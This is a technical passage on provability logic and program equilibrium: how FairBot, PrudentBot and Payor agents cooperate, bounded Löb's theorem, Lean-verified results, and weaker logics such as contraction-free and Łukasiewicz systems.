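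1. T ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, by RM.
2. T ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, by both designs.
3. T ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Nec, K and 4 are enough for the last step, and 4 can be replaced by a weaker form of introspection for which Löb's theorem still holds. RM and Nec alone are not enough. With a Rosser predicate that satisfies RM and 4 but not K, T proves ⊥ ↔ □⊥, so A and B can both be false without contradicting either FairBot's design. Two Payor agents that use the same predicate, however, must cooperate.

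FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that their theories only need a common part in which the Löbian argument works. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent", even though the two theories contradict each other.

### Groups of three or more

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, extended Payor's approach to a group. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ state that each of three members cooperates, and let U be the conjunction of all three. Each member may use its own proof system, with its own box □₁, □₂ or □₃. Write □ᵤφ for "every member's system proves φ". Member i cooperates if

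□ᵢ(□ᵤU → U).

In words, a member cooperates if it can prove that everyone would cooperate if everyone could prove it. The three conditions together give

T ⊢ □ᵤ(□ᵤU → U) → U,

which is the premise of Payor's lemma for the sentence U and the box □ᵤ. So T ⊢ U, and all three cooperate. If each member's box satisfies RM and Nec, so does □ᵤ, and the lemma needs nothing more.

The next table lists several other designs that Payor proposed. "A if φ" means that A cooperates whenever φ holds but may also cooperate for other reasons, while "exactly if" rules out other reasons. The first two designs are for two programs and the others are for three.

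| Design | Conditions | Laws used to prove cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cooperation | A exactly if □(A → B); B if □A | Nec, RM, 4 |
| Separate mechanism | A if □X; B if □A; X exactly if □(□X → B) | Nec, RM, 4 |
| Individual conditions | A₁ if □(□A₁ → A₂ ∧ A₃), and likewise for A₂ and A₃ | Nec, K, 4 |
| Shared mechanism | Each member if □X; X exactly if □(□X → U) | Nec |
| Critch's group | Each member if □(□U → U) | Nec, RM |

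The actual-cooperation design shows why the Payor agent has an inner box. Program B responds to a proof of A's cooperation, not to the cooperation itself, so T must prove A → □A before it can prove A → B. This step requires 4 and RM, and it fails if program A might cooperate for reasons that T cannot verify. T can prove □A → B without this step.

The design with a separate mechanism moves the decision out of program A. Since □X implies A, RM gives □□X → □A, and axiom 4 then gives □X → □A. By program B's design, □X → B follows. By Nec, T can prove the mechanism's condition, so T proves X, and then A and B.

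With individual conditions, the proof reduces the group one member at a time:

1. T ⊢ □A₂ ∧ □A₃ → A₁, because □A₂ and □A₃ together imply □(□A₁ → A₂ ∧ A₃), by K.
2. T ⊢ □A₃ → □(□A₂ → A₁), by step 1, RM and 4.
3. T ⊢ □A₃ → A₂, because □A₃ and □(□A₂ → A₁) together meet the second member's condition, by K. By symmetry, T ⊢ □A₃ → A₁.
4. T ⊢ □(□A₃ → A₁ ∧ A₂), by Nec. So T ⊢ A₃.
5. T ⊢ □A₃, by Nec. So T ⊢ A₁ ∧ A₂, by step 3.

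The shared mechanism needs the least logic. The members' designs directly imply □X → U, so by Nec the mechanism activates, and by Nec again everyone cooperates. But Payor warns that a group relying on one mechanism can be manipulated if nobody checks that mechanism reliably.

### When cooperation is safe

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Proving that FairBot is unexploitable requires no laws about the provability operator □. FairBot cooperates only if T proves that the opponent cooperates, and if T is sound, the opponent does. When the opponent is a program that always halts, T only has to be consistent, because if the opponent defected, T could prove this by calculation, contradicting its proof that the opponent cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the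 proof assistant Lean to check that a version of FairBot with limited proof length is unexploitable. It reports the same for a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

T itself generally cannot prove that FairBot is safe. The statement that program B does not exploit FairBot amounts to □P → P, where P is the statement that B cooperates with FairBot. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it proves P.

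A Payor agent, like FairBot, cooperates only if its opponent provably does, so it is unexploitable if T is sound. To see why, suppose a Payor agent A cooperates because T ⊢ □A → B. By Nec, T ⊢ □(□A → B), so T also proves that A cooperates (T ⊢ A). By Nec again, T ⊢ □A, and therefore T ⊢ B. When made outside T, this argument needs only Nec.

Proving the same fact inside T takes more:

| Line | T proves | Reason |
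|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → □(□A → B) | Design |
| 2 | A → □□(□A → B) | 4 |
| 3 | A → □A | Design and RM |
| 4 | A → □□A | 4 |
| 5 | □(□A → B) → (□□A → □B) | K |
| 6 | A → □B | Lines 1, 4 and 5 |

Both K and 4 matter here. Without 4, A → □B can fail. Let program B be DefectBot, so that B is false and A is equivalent to □¬□A, and take a chain of four worlds, each with access only to the next. Evaluating A from the last world back to the first gives true, false, false, true. At the first world, A is true but □B is false, so A → □B fails.

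RM, Nec, 4 and axiom P all hold in the following two-world model, but K does not. At world 1 the agent believes every non-empty set of worlds, and at world 2 it believes only the set containing both. Suppose B is ⊥ and A is true only at world 1. Then ¬□A is true only at world 2. The agent at world 1 believes ¬□A, as A requires, but does not believe ⊥, so A → □B fails there.

These models show that without K or 4, T may be unable to prove A → □B, so another program that requires a proof of this before cooperating might never find one. They do not show that a real Payor agent is exploitable, because the argument from outside T still applies.

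Two Payor agents that use a Rosser predicate satisfying RM are thus sure to cooperate, and each is safe if T is sound. Two FairBots that use the same predicate are equally safe, but they may both defect.

### Is there only one FairBot?

Under Löb's conditions, the Payor agent and FairBot have equivalent definitions. Line 6 of the table gives A → □B, and the proof for two Payor agents gives □B → A, so every Payor agent satisfies FairBot's definition. The converse, that every FairBot satisfies the Payor agent's definition, requires the internal form of Löb's theorem. If A is equivalent to □B, the Payor condition becomes □(□□B → B). This implies □(□B → B) by 4, and Löb's theorem then gives □B.

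A July 2026 follow-up to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, by the same author, concedes in its title that the "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot. The two definitions are not equivalent for every box, however. With the Rosser predicates above, A = B = ⊥ satisfies FairBot's definition but not the Payor agent's, since T proves □(□⊥ → ⊥).

*Is there only one FairBot* asks whether a program must be equivalent to FairBot if it cooperates with itself, is unexploitable, and decides only by what is provable about how its opponent treats it. A commenter, working with the language model Claude, found that the answer is yes for programs whose definitions have no nested boxes. Up to equivalence in GL, only four such programs are unexploitable. They cooperate under the conditions ⊥, □⊥, □B ∧ ¬□⊥ and □B respectively, and only the last, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself.

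A program that cooperates exactly when □□B holds will cooperate with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable if T is sound. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that the program defects against DefectBot. The program cooperates with DefectBot only if □□⊥ holds, so PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥. That is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove.

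Two programs that always make the same choices can differ in how easily they are exploited. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot therefore makes the same choice as FairBot against every opponent. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code will defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it. An opponent that decides only by what is provable about other programs' choices cannot exploit JustBot this way, because it must treat JustBot and FairBot the same.

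### Why PrudentBot uses a stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. They point out that one can describe many things as CooperateBots, even a cold virus that could have made its host sicker, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot, which requires it to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose the choice of a program X depends only on what is provable about how its opponent treats X, and T proves that X cooperates with FairBot. By Nec, T then proves that FairBot cooperates with X. So T proves that FairBot and CooperateBot make the same choice against X, and by the rule E, X must also cooperate with CooperateBot. The argument uses only Nec and E, so using a weaker box does not avoid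 this result.

PrudentBot's definition involves a third program, DefectBot, which makes consistency relevant. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥. A consistent T cannot prove this, although FairBot does defect. T also cannot prove that FairBot defects against any other opponent, because showing that something is unprovable in T requires proving that T is consistent.

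PA+1 supplies the missing assumption. Write B′ for "program B cooperates with DefectBot". PrudentBot's condition is then

□B ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬B′).

| Opponent | B′ is equivalent to | The test on the right becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | □⊥ | Provable | Both cooperate, by Löb's theorem |
| PrudentBot | □⊥ | Provable | Both cooperate, by Löb's theorem |
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | □□⊥, false if PA is sound | Only CooperateBot cooperates |
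| DefectBot | ⊥ | Provable | Both defect, because □B is □⊥ |

If PrudentBot ran the test in PA instead, its condition for cooperating with FairBot or with itself would include □¬□⊥. In GL this is equivalent to □⊥, so PrudentBot would defect against both. MNP adds ¬□⊥ to MN, so PA+1 is unnecessary there. But two PrudentBots then face the same problem as two FairBots, because MNP lacks Löb's theorem.

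PrudentBot would cooperate with more opponents if its test used a still stronger theory. With PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, it would cooperate with the program whose condition is □□B. But no fixed number of consistency axioms is enough for every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow FairBots, each relying on more consistency assumptions than the last. Every program of the kind they study that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with any sufficiently slow FairBot in the series.

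Commenters on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* tried to remove the third program. One proposal was to cooperate if both □(□A → B) and □(□¬A → ¬B), which require the opponent to cooperate if A provably cooperates and defect if A provably defects. Against FairBot, the second condition requires a proof of □¬A → ¬□A, an instance of the consistency schema. If T had such a proof, it would prove A by Nec, and then □A and ¬□¬A. Since □⊥ implies □¬A, it would also prove ¬□⊥. So with ordinary provability the program defects against FairBot, and the commenter who proposed it recognised that it fails without the consistency assumption. A Rosser predicate that satisfies the schema removes this obstacle, because both conditions become provable and the program cooperates.

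### One defector in Critch's group

Critch presents the group condition as a way to build unexploitable agents, but whether it succeeds depends on what the members can prove about consistency. Suppose first that all members use the same box and that the third always defects, so that T ⊢ ¬A₃ and therefore T ⊢ ¬U. Since U is equivalent to ⊥, RM makes □U equivalent to □⊥. The sentence □U → U is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, and by RM the condition of the other two members becomes

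□(¬□⊥).

These programs cooperate with a known defector if they can prove the consistency of T, the theory they use for proofs. With ordinary provability, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof as long as T is consistent, so the programs defect.

In MNP nothing prevents it:

| Line | The members' theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬U | The third member always defects |
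| 2 | □U → □⊥ | RM |
| 3 | ¬□U | Axiom P |
| 4 | □U → U | Line 3 |
| 5 | □(□U → U) | Nec |
| 6 | A₁ ∧ A₂ | The members' design |

The first two members cooperate and the third exploits them. An actual prover can have such a box, because Kogure and Kurahashi construct a Rosser predicate whose laws are exactly those of MNP. Every Rosser predicate has this problem, even without RM, because whenever T proves ¬U it also proves ¬□U.

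Ordinary provability is not always safe either, because Critch's theorem lets the members use different systems. For example, the first member might use PA+1 and the others PA. The sentence □ᵤU → U now means that at least one of the three systems is consistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the first member proves the sentence and cooperates. The second member cannot prove it in PA and defects, as does the third. The first member is therefore exploited even though all three systems are sound. All three members would have cooperated if the third had followed the group's rule.

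Readers of Critch's theorem traced the trouble to the fact that a member also cooperates if it can prove that no argument for universal cooperation exists. They asked why an agent would want to behave this way. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, a member can never prove that no such argument exists. This is correct for members that share one consistent theory with ordinary provability, but it does not cover MNP or members of different strengths.

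Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, objects to cooperation based on Löb's theorem partly because it can depend on which of two theories an agent uses, even if the agent is confident that both are sound. Critch's group avoids Löb's theorem in proving cooperation, but its safety is similarly sensitive to the choice of theory.

The weakness lies in the sentence that the members test. A defector makes U refutable, and a member that can also refute □U can then prove □U → U vacuously. Payor's individual conditions avoid this. Suppose the first member cooperates exactly if □(□A₁ → A₂ ∧ A₃), and it finds the required proof. Then T proves A₁ by Nec, □A₁ by Nec again, and therefore A₃. But T refutes A₃, so a consistent T has no such proof, whether or not it can prove ¬□⊥.

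The shared mechanism is also safe if the members cooperate only when □X. If T proved X, it would prove □(□X → U), and so □X → U by the converse of Nec. It would also prove □X, and therefore U, which it refutes. With a Rosser predicate, a group can have both guaranteed cooperation and protection against a defector if T is sound and every member can trust the mechanism.

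## Cooperation when proofs have limited length

A FairBot must limit the length of the proofs it searches for, or it may never give an answer. The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. A search for such a proof always ends, but the laws of □ must now account for proof lengths, and an argument for cooperation works only if every proof it relies on fits within the limit.

### A fixed limit

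For a fixed k, Nec fails because the shortest proof of a theorem may have more than k symbols. Löb's theorem also fails, because T ⊢ □ₖφ → φ for every φ, including those that are not theorems. If some text of up to k symbols is a proof of φ, then T proves φ. If none is, T proves ¬□ₖφ, since there are only finitely many such texts to check.

An agent can prove that every action with a safety proof of at most k symbols is safe by checking each such proof, since there are only finitely many. But this requires the agent to examine every proof its successor could find, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

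Löb's theorem becomes relevant again when a single proof has to cover every k. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for this case. The proof uses the following laws, where lg k is the number of binary digits of k.

| Law | Version with lengths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nec | If T proves φ in n symbols, then T ⊢ □ₙφ | The proof of □ₙφ has at most e(n) symbols |
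| K | □ₘ(φ→ψ) → (□ₙφ → □ₛψ) | s = m + n + c |
| 4 | □ₙφ → □ₛ□ₙφ | s = e(n) |
| Instantiation | If T proves in n symbols that φ(k) holds for every k, it proves that □ₛφ(k) holds for every k | s = 2n + C + lg k |

The function e measures how much longer a proof becomes when T verifies it, and c and C are constants. Critch assumes that T can represent computable functions, write the number k in about lg k symbols, and introduce abbreviations. Abbreviations keep c constant because a long formula has to be written out only once. Critch considers it reasonable to expect e to be linear for practical theorem provers, because checking a proof mostly consists of comparing strings.

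### The bounded theorem and its proof

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function. Critch's theorem states that if

T ⊢ ∀k (□ₛp(k) → p(k)), where s = f(k),

then there is a threshold above which T proves p(k) for all k. The growth condition is that f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of e(A · lg k), for every constant A.

The proof follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem, but its fixed point ψ(k) has its own proof-length limit m, which depends on k. The table sets f(k) = k and uses invented values: c = C = 100, e(n) = 10n, 1,000 symbols for the proof of line 1, and 20,000 for the proof of line 7.

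| Line | T proves, for every k | Reason | Length or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)) | Fixed point | 1,000 symbols |
| 2 | □ᵣ(ψ(k) → (□ₘψ(k) → p(k))) | Nec, instantiation | r = 2,100 + lg k |
| 3 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₛ(□ₘψ(k) → p(k)) | K | s = m + 2,200 + lg k |
| 4 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₜ□ₘψ(k) | 4 | t = 10m |
| 5 | □ₘψ(k) → □ᵤp(k) | K | u = 11m + 2,300 + lg k |
| 6 | □ₘψ(k) → p(k) | Hypothesis | Needs u ≤ k |
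| 7 | ψ(k) | Lines 1 and 6 | 20,000 symbols |
| 8 | □ᵥψ(k) | Nec, instantiation | v = 40,100 + lg k |
| 9 | p(k) | Lines 6 and 8 | Needs v ≤ m |

m must be large enough for the last line and small enough for line 6. Let m be k/12, rounded down, if k is at least 30,000, and 0 otherwise. Line 6 then holds for k below 30,000 because no proof has 0 symbols, and for all other k because u ≤ k. Line 9 requires m to be at least 40,100 + lg k, which is true from k = 481,428 onward, so T proves p(k) for all such k.

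The growth condition comes from the same two requirements. The limit v grows like lg k, so m must grow at least as fast, and the proof in line 5 must leave room for e(m). A linear e leaves plenty of room, but if e(n) were 2ⁿ, then e(A · lg k) would be about kᴬ, and the argument would fail for f(k) = k.

T must also be able to prove that f grows fast enough. Let p(k) state that no number up to k codes a proof of ⊥, and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If p(k) is false, f(k) is 0 and the hypothesis holds trivially, so T proves the hypothesis for every k. If T is consistent, f(k) is k for every k, and the growth condition is true. But the conclusion would let T prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

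The 2016 proof uses the growth inequalities inside T but establishes only that they are true, not that T can prove them. *Math for AI safety* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof, and this is probably that gap. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. The correction does not affect simple cases such as f(k) = k with a linear e, because T can prove the inequalities there.

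### Bounded FairBots

FairBotₖ cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself". By the program's design, T ⊢ ∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k)), so by the bounded theorem, the two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the copies would cooperate, and all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

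Nobody has computed the threshold for a standard proof system, but there is an easy lower bound in the system that Duclaux and colleagues use. A proof in that system is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so two FairBots defect if k is smaller than the length of the sentence that describes their cooperation. *Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, along with the question of whether it grows polynomially with program length. It suggests starting with a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

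Even a modest threshold would make a blind search infeasible, because the number of texts of k symbols grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what programs do instead of running them.

The programs can differ in both their code and their limits. But a proof limited to 1,000 symbols has no room for an opponent's limit that is more than 1,000 digits long. Critch therefore lets each program search proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's code. If e is linear, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. Any two programs that provably cooperate upon finding a proof within this length that the other cooperates will cooperate with each other if both values of k are large enough.

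Bounded Löb can also guarantee defection. One example is a program that defects exactly if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. A proof that the program defects is almost a proof of this implication, which holds trivially if the program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore defects against every opponent when k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues used this argument to refute a published claim that the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

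### Machine-checked proofs

Duclaux and co-authors first used Lean to check cooperation of this kind in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, including each program against itself. The researchers wrote and checked a proof of the outcome for each pair, and an automated pipeline then proved 40 of the results again by itself. According to *Math for AI safety*, the version of Critch's theorem behind this work concerns a specially designed proof calculus.

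In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues proved the theorem for Peano arithmetic with two added constants for the actions. They proved that e is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 and that T can verify this bound, whereas earlier work had assumed that e is linear. Until then, bounded Löb and the cooperation of two FairBots had been conditional on such a bound. Removing the condition took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, most of them written by language models.

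A polynomial is enough because the proof applies e only to proofs whose length is at most a power of lg k. However, the polynomial bound is a poor guide to practical limits. Even without the constants, (lg k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². Checking may take far less work than the proved bound allows, so the true threshold may be far lower too.

The same paper shows how FairBotₖ and CupodBot act against each other, and the argument needs no axiom about the provability operator □. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, in at most k symbols, that its opponent defects. Swapping the names of the two actions turns FairBotₖ into CupodBot and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices against each other. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so for every k it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

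### Proving that a search failed

PrudentBot needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is a FairBot, the proof must show that the opponent's proof search fails. T can always prove such a failure with a proof that goes through every text up to the length limit, but this proof may be too long for a program with the same limit to find.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof in T, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, T would have proved a false sentence. So if T is sound, the search fails and the program defects. The sentence "this program defects" is then true, but it has no proof in T of k symbols or fewer.

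The general question is how many symbols T needs to prove ¬□ₙ⊥. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that T needs at least n^ε, for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as open whether about n symbols are enough. Several outcomes depend on the answer, including whether a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both its tests cooperates with FairBotₖ or with a copy of itself. Giving the second test an exponentially larger limit would serve the same purpose as PA+1 does when proofs are unlimited, because it would leave room to check every shorter text.

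### A bounded Payor lemma

Critch has sketched a bounded version of Payor's lemma with three lengths. Suppose x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x", and this equivalence has a short proof. Then x should have a proof of medium length. Critch presented this as a belief, without precise calculations, but one can supply them from the bounded forms of Nec and K. Suppose that

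T ⊢ □ₙ(□ₘx → x) → x.

1. T ⊢ □ₘx → □ₛ(□ₘx → x), by Nec and K. Here s is m plus a small overhead.
2. If s ≤ n, then T ⊢ □ₘx → x, by the hypothesis. Let t be the length of this proof.
3. T ⊢ □ₜ(□ₘx → x), by Nec.
4. If t ≤ n, then T ⊢ x, by the hypothesis.

The outer limit n must therefore exceed both the inner limit m and the length of the argument. Since the proof does not use axiom 4, no limit has to leave room for e(m). With the invented figures used earlier and an argument of the same length, an outer limit of about 40,000 symbols would be enough, compared with 481,428 for Löb's theorem. Critch estimates that Payor's approach makes proofs about three times shorter, but that estimate compares the number of lines in proofs without length limits.

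A program can be exploitable if its outer proof limit is long and its inner one is short. Suppose program A cooperates exactly if □ₙ(□ₘA → B), and its opponent always defects. Let n be large enough for a proof in T to check every text of up to m symbols. If one of these texts proves A, then A cooperates, provided T is sound. If none does, T can prove ¬□ₘA within n symbols. This trivially implies □ₘA → B, so A cooperates in this case too. Critch's group had the same problem with Rosser predicates.

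The program needs an inner limit m of at least e(n) plus a small overhead to be safe. With that limit, if the program finds the proof it is looking for, T can prove A within m symbols. □ₘA is then true, and if T is sound, the opponent cooperates. But the bounded lemma requires n to be larger than m, so no single pair of limits can satisfy both requirements.

One proposed remedy is a program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, with an inner limit that increases with n. The proposal sets the inner limit to n plus a constant, which is too small if checking a proof makes it much longer. With e(n) plus an overhead as the inner limit, each program is safe if T is sound, and two such programs A and B still cooperate:

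1. T ⊢ □ₛB → A, for every s slightly below k. A proof of B is almost a proof of the implication that program A looks for, because B is its conclusion.
2. This proof has some length j, which grows only like lg k. Let s be the inner limit that goes with j. If k is large enough, s is below k and step 1 applies to it.
3. Program B therefore finds a proof of □ₛB → A when it reaches n = j, and cooperates. By symmetry, so does program A.

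This argument uses only the bounded forms of Nec and K. However, k must exceed e(j), so the safe design again requires the growth condition of Critch's theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues checked a related result in Lean. Their program, which has no inner box, cooperates if it can prove in at most k symbols that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. For all sufficiently large k, it cooperates with itself and with FairBotₖ.

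## Weaker background logic and weaker arithmetic

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the laws of □, a background logic with rules for using assumptions, and enough arithmetic to describe proofs. Weakening the logic or the arithmetic can block the theorem, but an agent needs both to plan and calculate.

### Using an assumption twice

Contraction is the step from φ → (φ → χ) to φ → χ. The liar argument, Montague's proof and Löb's proof each use this step once.

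| Argument | Before contraction | After contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | True(⌜λ⌝) → (True(⌜λ⌝) → ⊥) | ¬True(⌜λ⌝) |
| Montague | □λ → (□λ → ⊥) | ¬□λ |
| Löb | □ψ → (□ψ → □φ) | □ψ → □φ |

The proof that a consistent theory cannot prove Gödel's sentence G does not need contraction. The proof assumes that G is a theorem, and a theorem can be used any number of times even without contraction. A consistent agent whose logic lacks contraction therefore still cannot prove G.

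Curry's paradox shows the role of contraction most directly. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to κ → π, where π is any sentence at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) derives π as follows:

1. Suppose κ. Then κ → π, by the equivalence.
2. So π, by modus ponens. This step uses the supposition κ a second time.
3. Without the supposition, then, κ → π.
4. So κ, by the equivalence, and π, by modus ponens.

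Löb's sentence ψ, which is equivalent to □ψ → φ, has the same form apart from the box. Leon Henkin, who refereed Löb's paper, noticed that its proof method leads to this paradox.

Curry's paradox does not involve negation, so weakening the laws of negation cannot block it. Löb's theorem still holds in intuitionistic logic for the same reason. Its proof uses only implication, and intuitionistic implication allows contraction. Visser notes that the construction of the cautious predicate △, which satisfies Löb's conditions, also works for Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA. An agent that switched to intuitionistic logic could no longer argue by cases from "φ or not φ" and would still face the Löbian obstacle.

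Some logicians block Curry's paradox at step 3 instead, by denying that a derivation of π from κ always justifies asserting κ → π. This is less helpful to an agent that reasons about its own inferences. Suppose the agent has a predicate for "ψ follows from φ". It can assert that ψ follows from φ whenever it has derived ψ from φ, and it can infer ψ from that assertion together with φ. The paradox then returns for a sentence equivalent to "⊥ follows from this sentence". Giving up contraction blocks this version too, because the argument uses the sentence twice.

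Without contraction, each assumption can be used only once. If an agent's proof that a plan works uses the assumption "the bridge is open" twice, the agent can conclude only "if the bridge is open, then if the bridge is open, the plan works". It can still reuse anything it has proved without assumptions, so the restriction mainly affects hypothetical reasoning.

### The second theorem with almost no logic

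In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018) study how much logic the theorem needs. They start with only a set of sentences, a reflexive and transitive relation "x implies y", and two special sentences, ⊤ (an axiom) and ⊥ (a contradiction). The language need not have any connectives, even negation, so refutability requires its own operator, ⊠.

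| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| C1 | If x implies y, then □x implies □y, and ⊠y implies ⊠x |
| C2 | ⊠⊥ is provable |
| C3 | If x implies both □y and ⊠y, then x implies ⊠⊤ |
| C4 | ⊠x implies □⊠x |
| C5 | Every sentence implies ⊤ |

The sentence ⊠⊤ expresses inconsistency, so refuting it amounts to proving consistency. The proof uses Jeroslow's idea of taking a sentence p that is equivalent to ⊠p, the statement that p is refutable.

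1. ⊠p implies □⊠p by C4, and therefore □p by C1.
2. So ⊠p implies both □p and ⊠p, and therefore ⊠⊤ by C3. Since p is equivalent to ⊠p, it also implies ⊠⊤.
3. Suppose the theory refutes ⊠⊤. Then it also refutes p, which means that p implies ⊥.
4. By C1, ⊠⊥ implies ⊠p. By C2, the theory then proves ⊠p, and hence p, so it is inconsistent.

The first four conditions are therefore enough for the second theorem. With C5, every such p is equivalent to ⊠⊤.

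The proof of C3 implicitly uses contraction, the rule that one may use an assumption more than once. If the logic has an implication and □ satisfies Löb's conditions, then □y and □¬y together imply □⊥. In C3, both premises come from a single sentence x, so the proof uses x twice. C5 requires weakening, the rule that one may add an unused assumption. Beklemishev and Shamkanov show that the argument needs these rules only for sentences that begin with a box, and a theory can have contraction for those sentences without having it in general. They report that Shamkanov found this to be true of a version of Peano arithmetic, so the second theorem still applies there.

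### A logic in which Löb's theorem fails

Beklemishev and Shamkanov also construct a logic, S, in which contraction fails even for boxed sentences. S has Nec, K, 4 and weakening, and it has a fixed point for every formula whose variable occurs only inside boxes. S does not prove □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, the internal form of the second theorem. Löb's rule also fails, and the counterexample is a Henkin sentence H, equivalent to □H. In S a proof of H has to contain a proof of □H, which has to contain a shorter proof of H, and so on, so H has no finite proof.

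The fixed points are also no longer unique. In GL, all Henkin sentences are provable and therefore equivalent, and all Gödel sentences are equivalent to ¬□⊥. S has infinitely many pairwise inequivalent Henkin sentences, and likewise for Gödel sentences. An agent reasoning in S therefore could not assume that two self-referential designs with the same specification behave alike.

Without contraction, the search for a proof that two FairBots cooperate runs into the same regress as it does for H, so S does not prove that they cooperate. Payor's lemma holds in S, so two Payor agents still provably cooperate. But the lemma's proof begins with x → (□x → x), which requires weakening because the assumption □x is not used. Relevance logics typically allow contraction but not weakening. Löb's proof does not need weakening, so it still works in these logics if □ satisfies Löb's conditions, but the six-line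 proof of Payor's lemma fails at its first line.

S does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. Beklemishev and Shamkanov believed that an extension of S could, but had not confirmed it. They called S a toy example and said that convincing mathematical theories of this kind were still missing. They also described a variant that allows infinitely long proofs, in which Löb's rule holds but the internal form of the second theorem still fails.

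### Truth with values between 0 and 1

Tarski's theorem also depends on contraction, so a logic without it might allow a theory to have its own truth predicate. The best-studied candidates are the many-valued logics of Jan Łukasiewicz, where 1 means true and 0 means false. If φ has value a, then ¬φ has value 1 − a. If χ has value b, then φ → χ has value 1 when a ≤ b and value 1 − a + b otherwise. The liar sentence and its negation both get value ½. Contraction fails because, if φ has value ½, then φ → (φ → ⊥) has value 1 but φ → ⊥ has value ½.

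Adding a single middle value is not enough, because a sentence γ equivalent to γ → (γ → ⊥) would have to take the value ⅔. With n copies of γ in front of ⊥, the required value is n/(n + 1), so every logic with finitely many values fails for some n. The infinite-valued logic, which uses all real numbers from 0 to 1, includes all these values.

Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, proved that in infinite-valued Łukasiewicz logic, PA remains consistent when one adds a truth predicate satisfying all the biconditionals True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that PA has the same theorems in this logic as in classical logic, so ordinary calculation is unaffected. But Restall also proved that adding the truth predicate makes the theory ω-inconsistent.

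The trouble comes from a sentence that quantifies over the number of copies. Write γ →ⁿ ⊥ for the formula with n copies of γ in front of ⊥, and let γ be equivalent to "for some n, γ →ⁿ ⊥ is true". If γ has value 0.9, each copy adds 0.1 to the value of γ →ⁿ ⊥, which reaches 1 when n is 10, so γ should have value 1. The same happens for any value below 1. But if γ has value 1, then γ →ⁿ ⊥ has value 0 for every n, so γ should have value 0. No value works if n ranges over the ordinary natural numbers.

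Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, derives the problem inside the theory:

1. The theory proves γ → ∃n (γ →ⁿ ⊥), by the fixed point.
2. It then proves ∃n (γ → (γ →ⁿ ⊥)), by moving the quantifier outside the implication.
3. The formula inside has n + 1 copies of γ, so the theory proves ∃n (γ →ⁿ ⊥), and hence γ.
4. For any particular n, however, γ →ⁿ ⊥ and γ give ⊥ after n uses of modus ponens.

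The theory therefore proves that some number has a certain property, even though assuming that any particular number has it leads to a contradiction. Bacon identifies two fairly strong sublogics that do not permit step 2, but does not show that either can support a truth predicate over the ordinary numbers.

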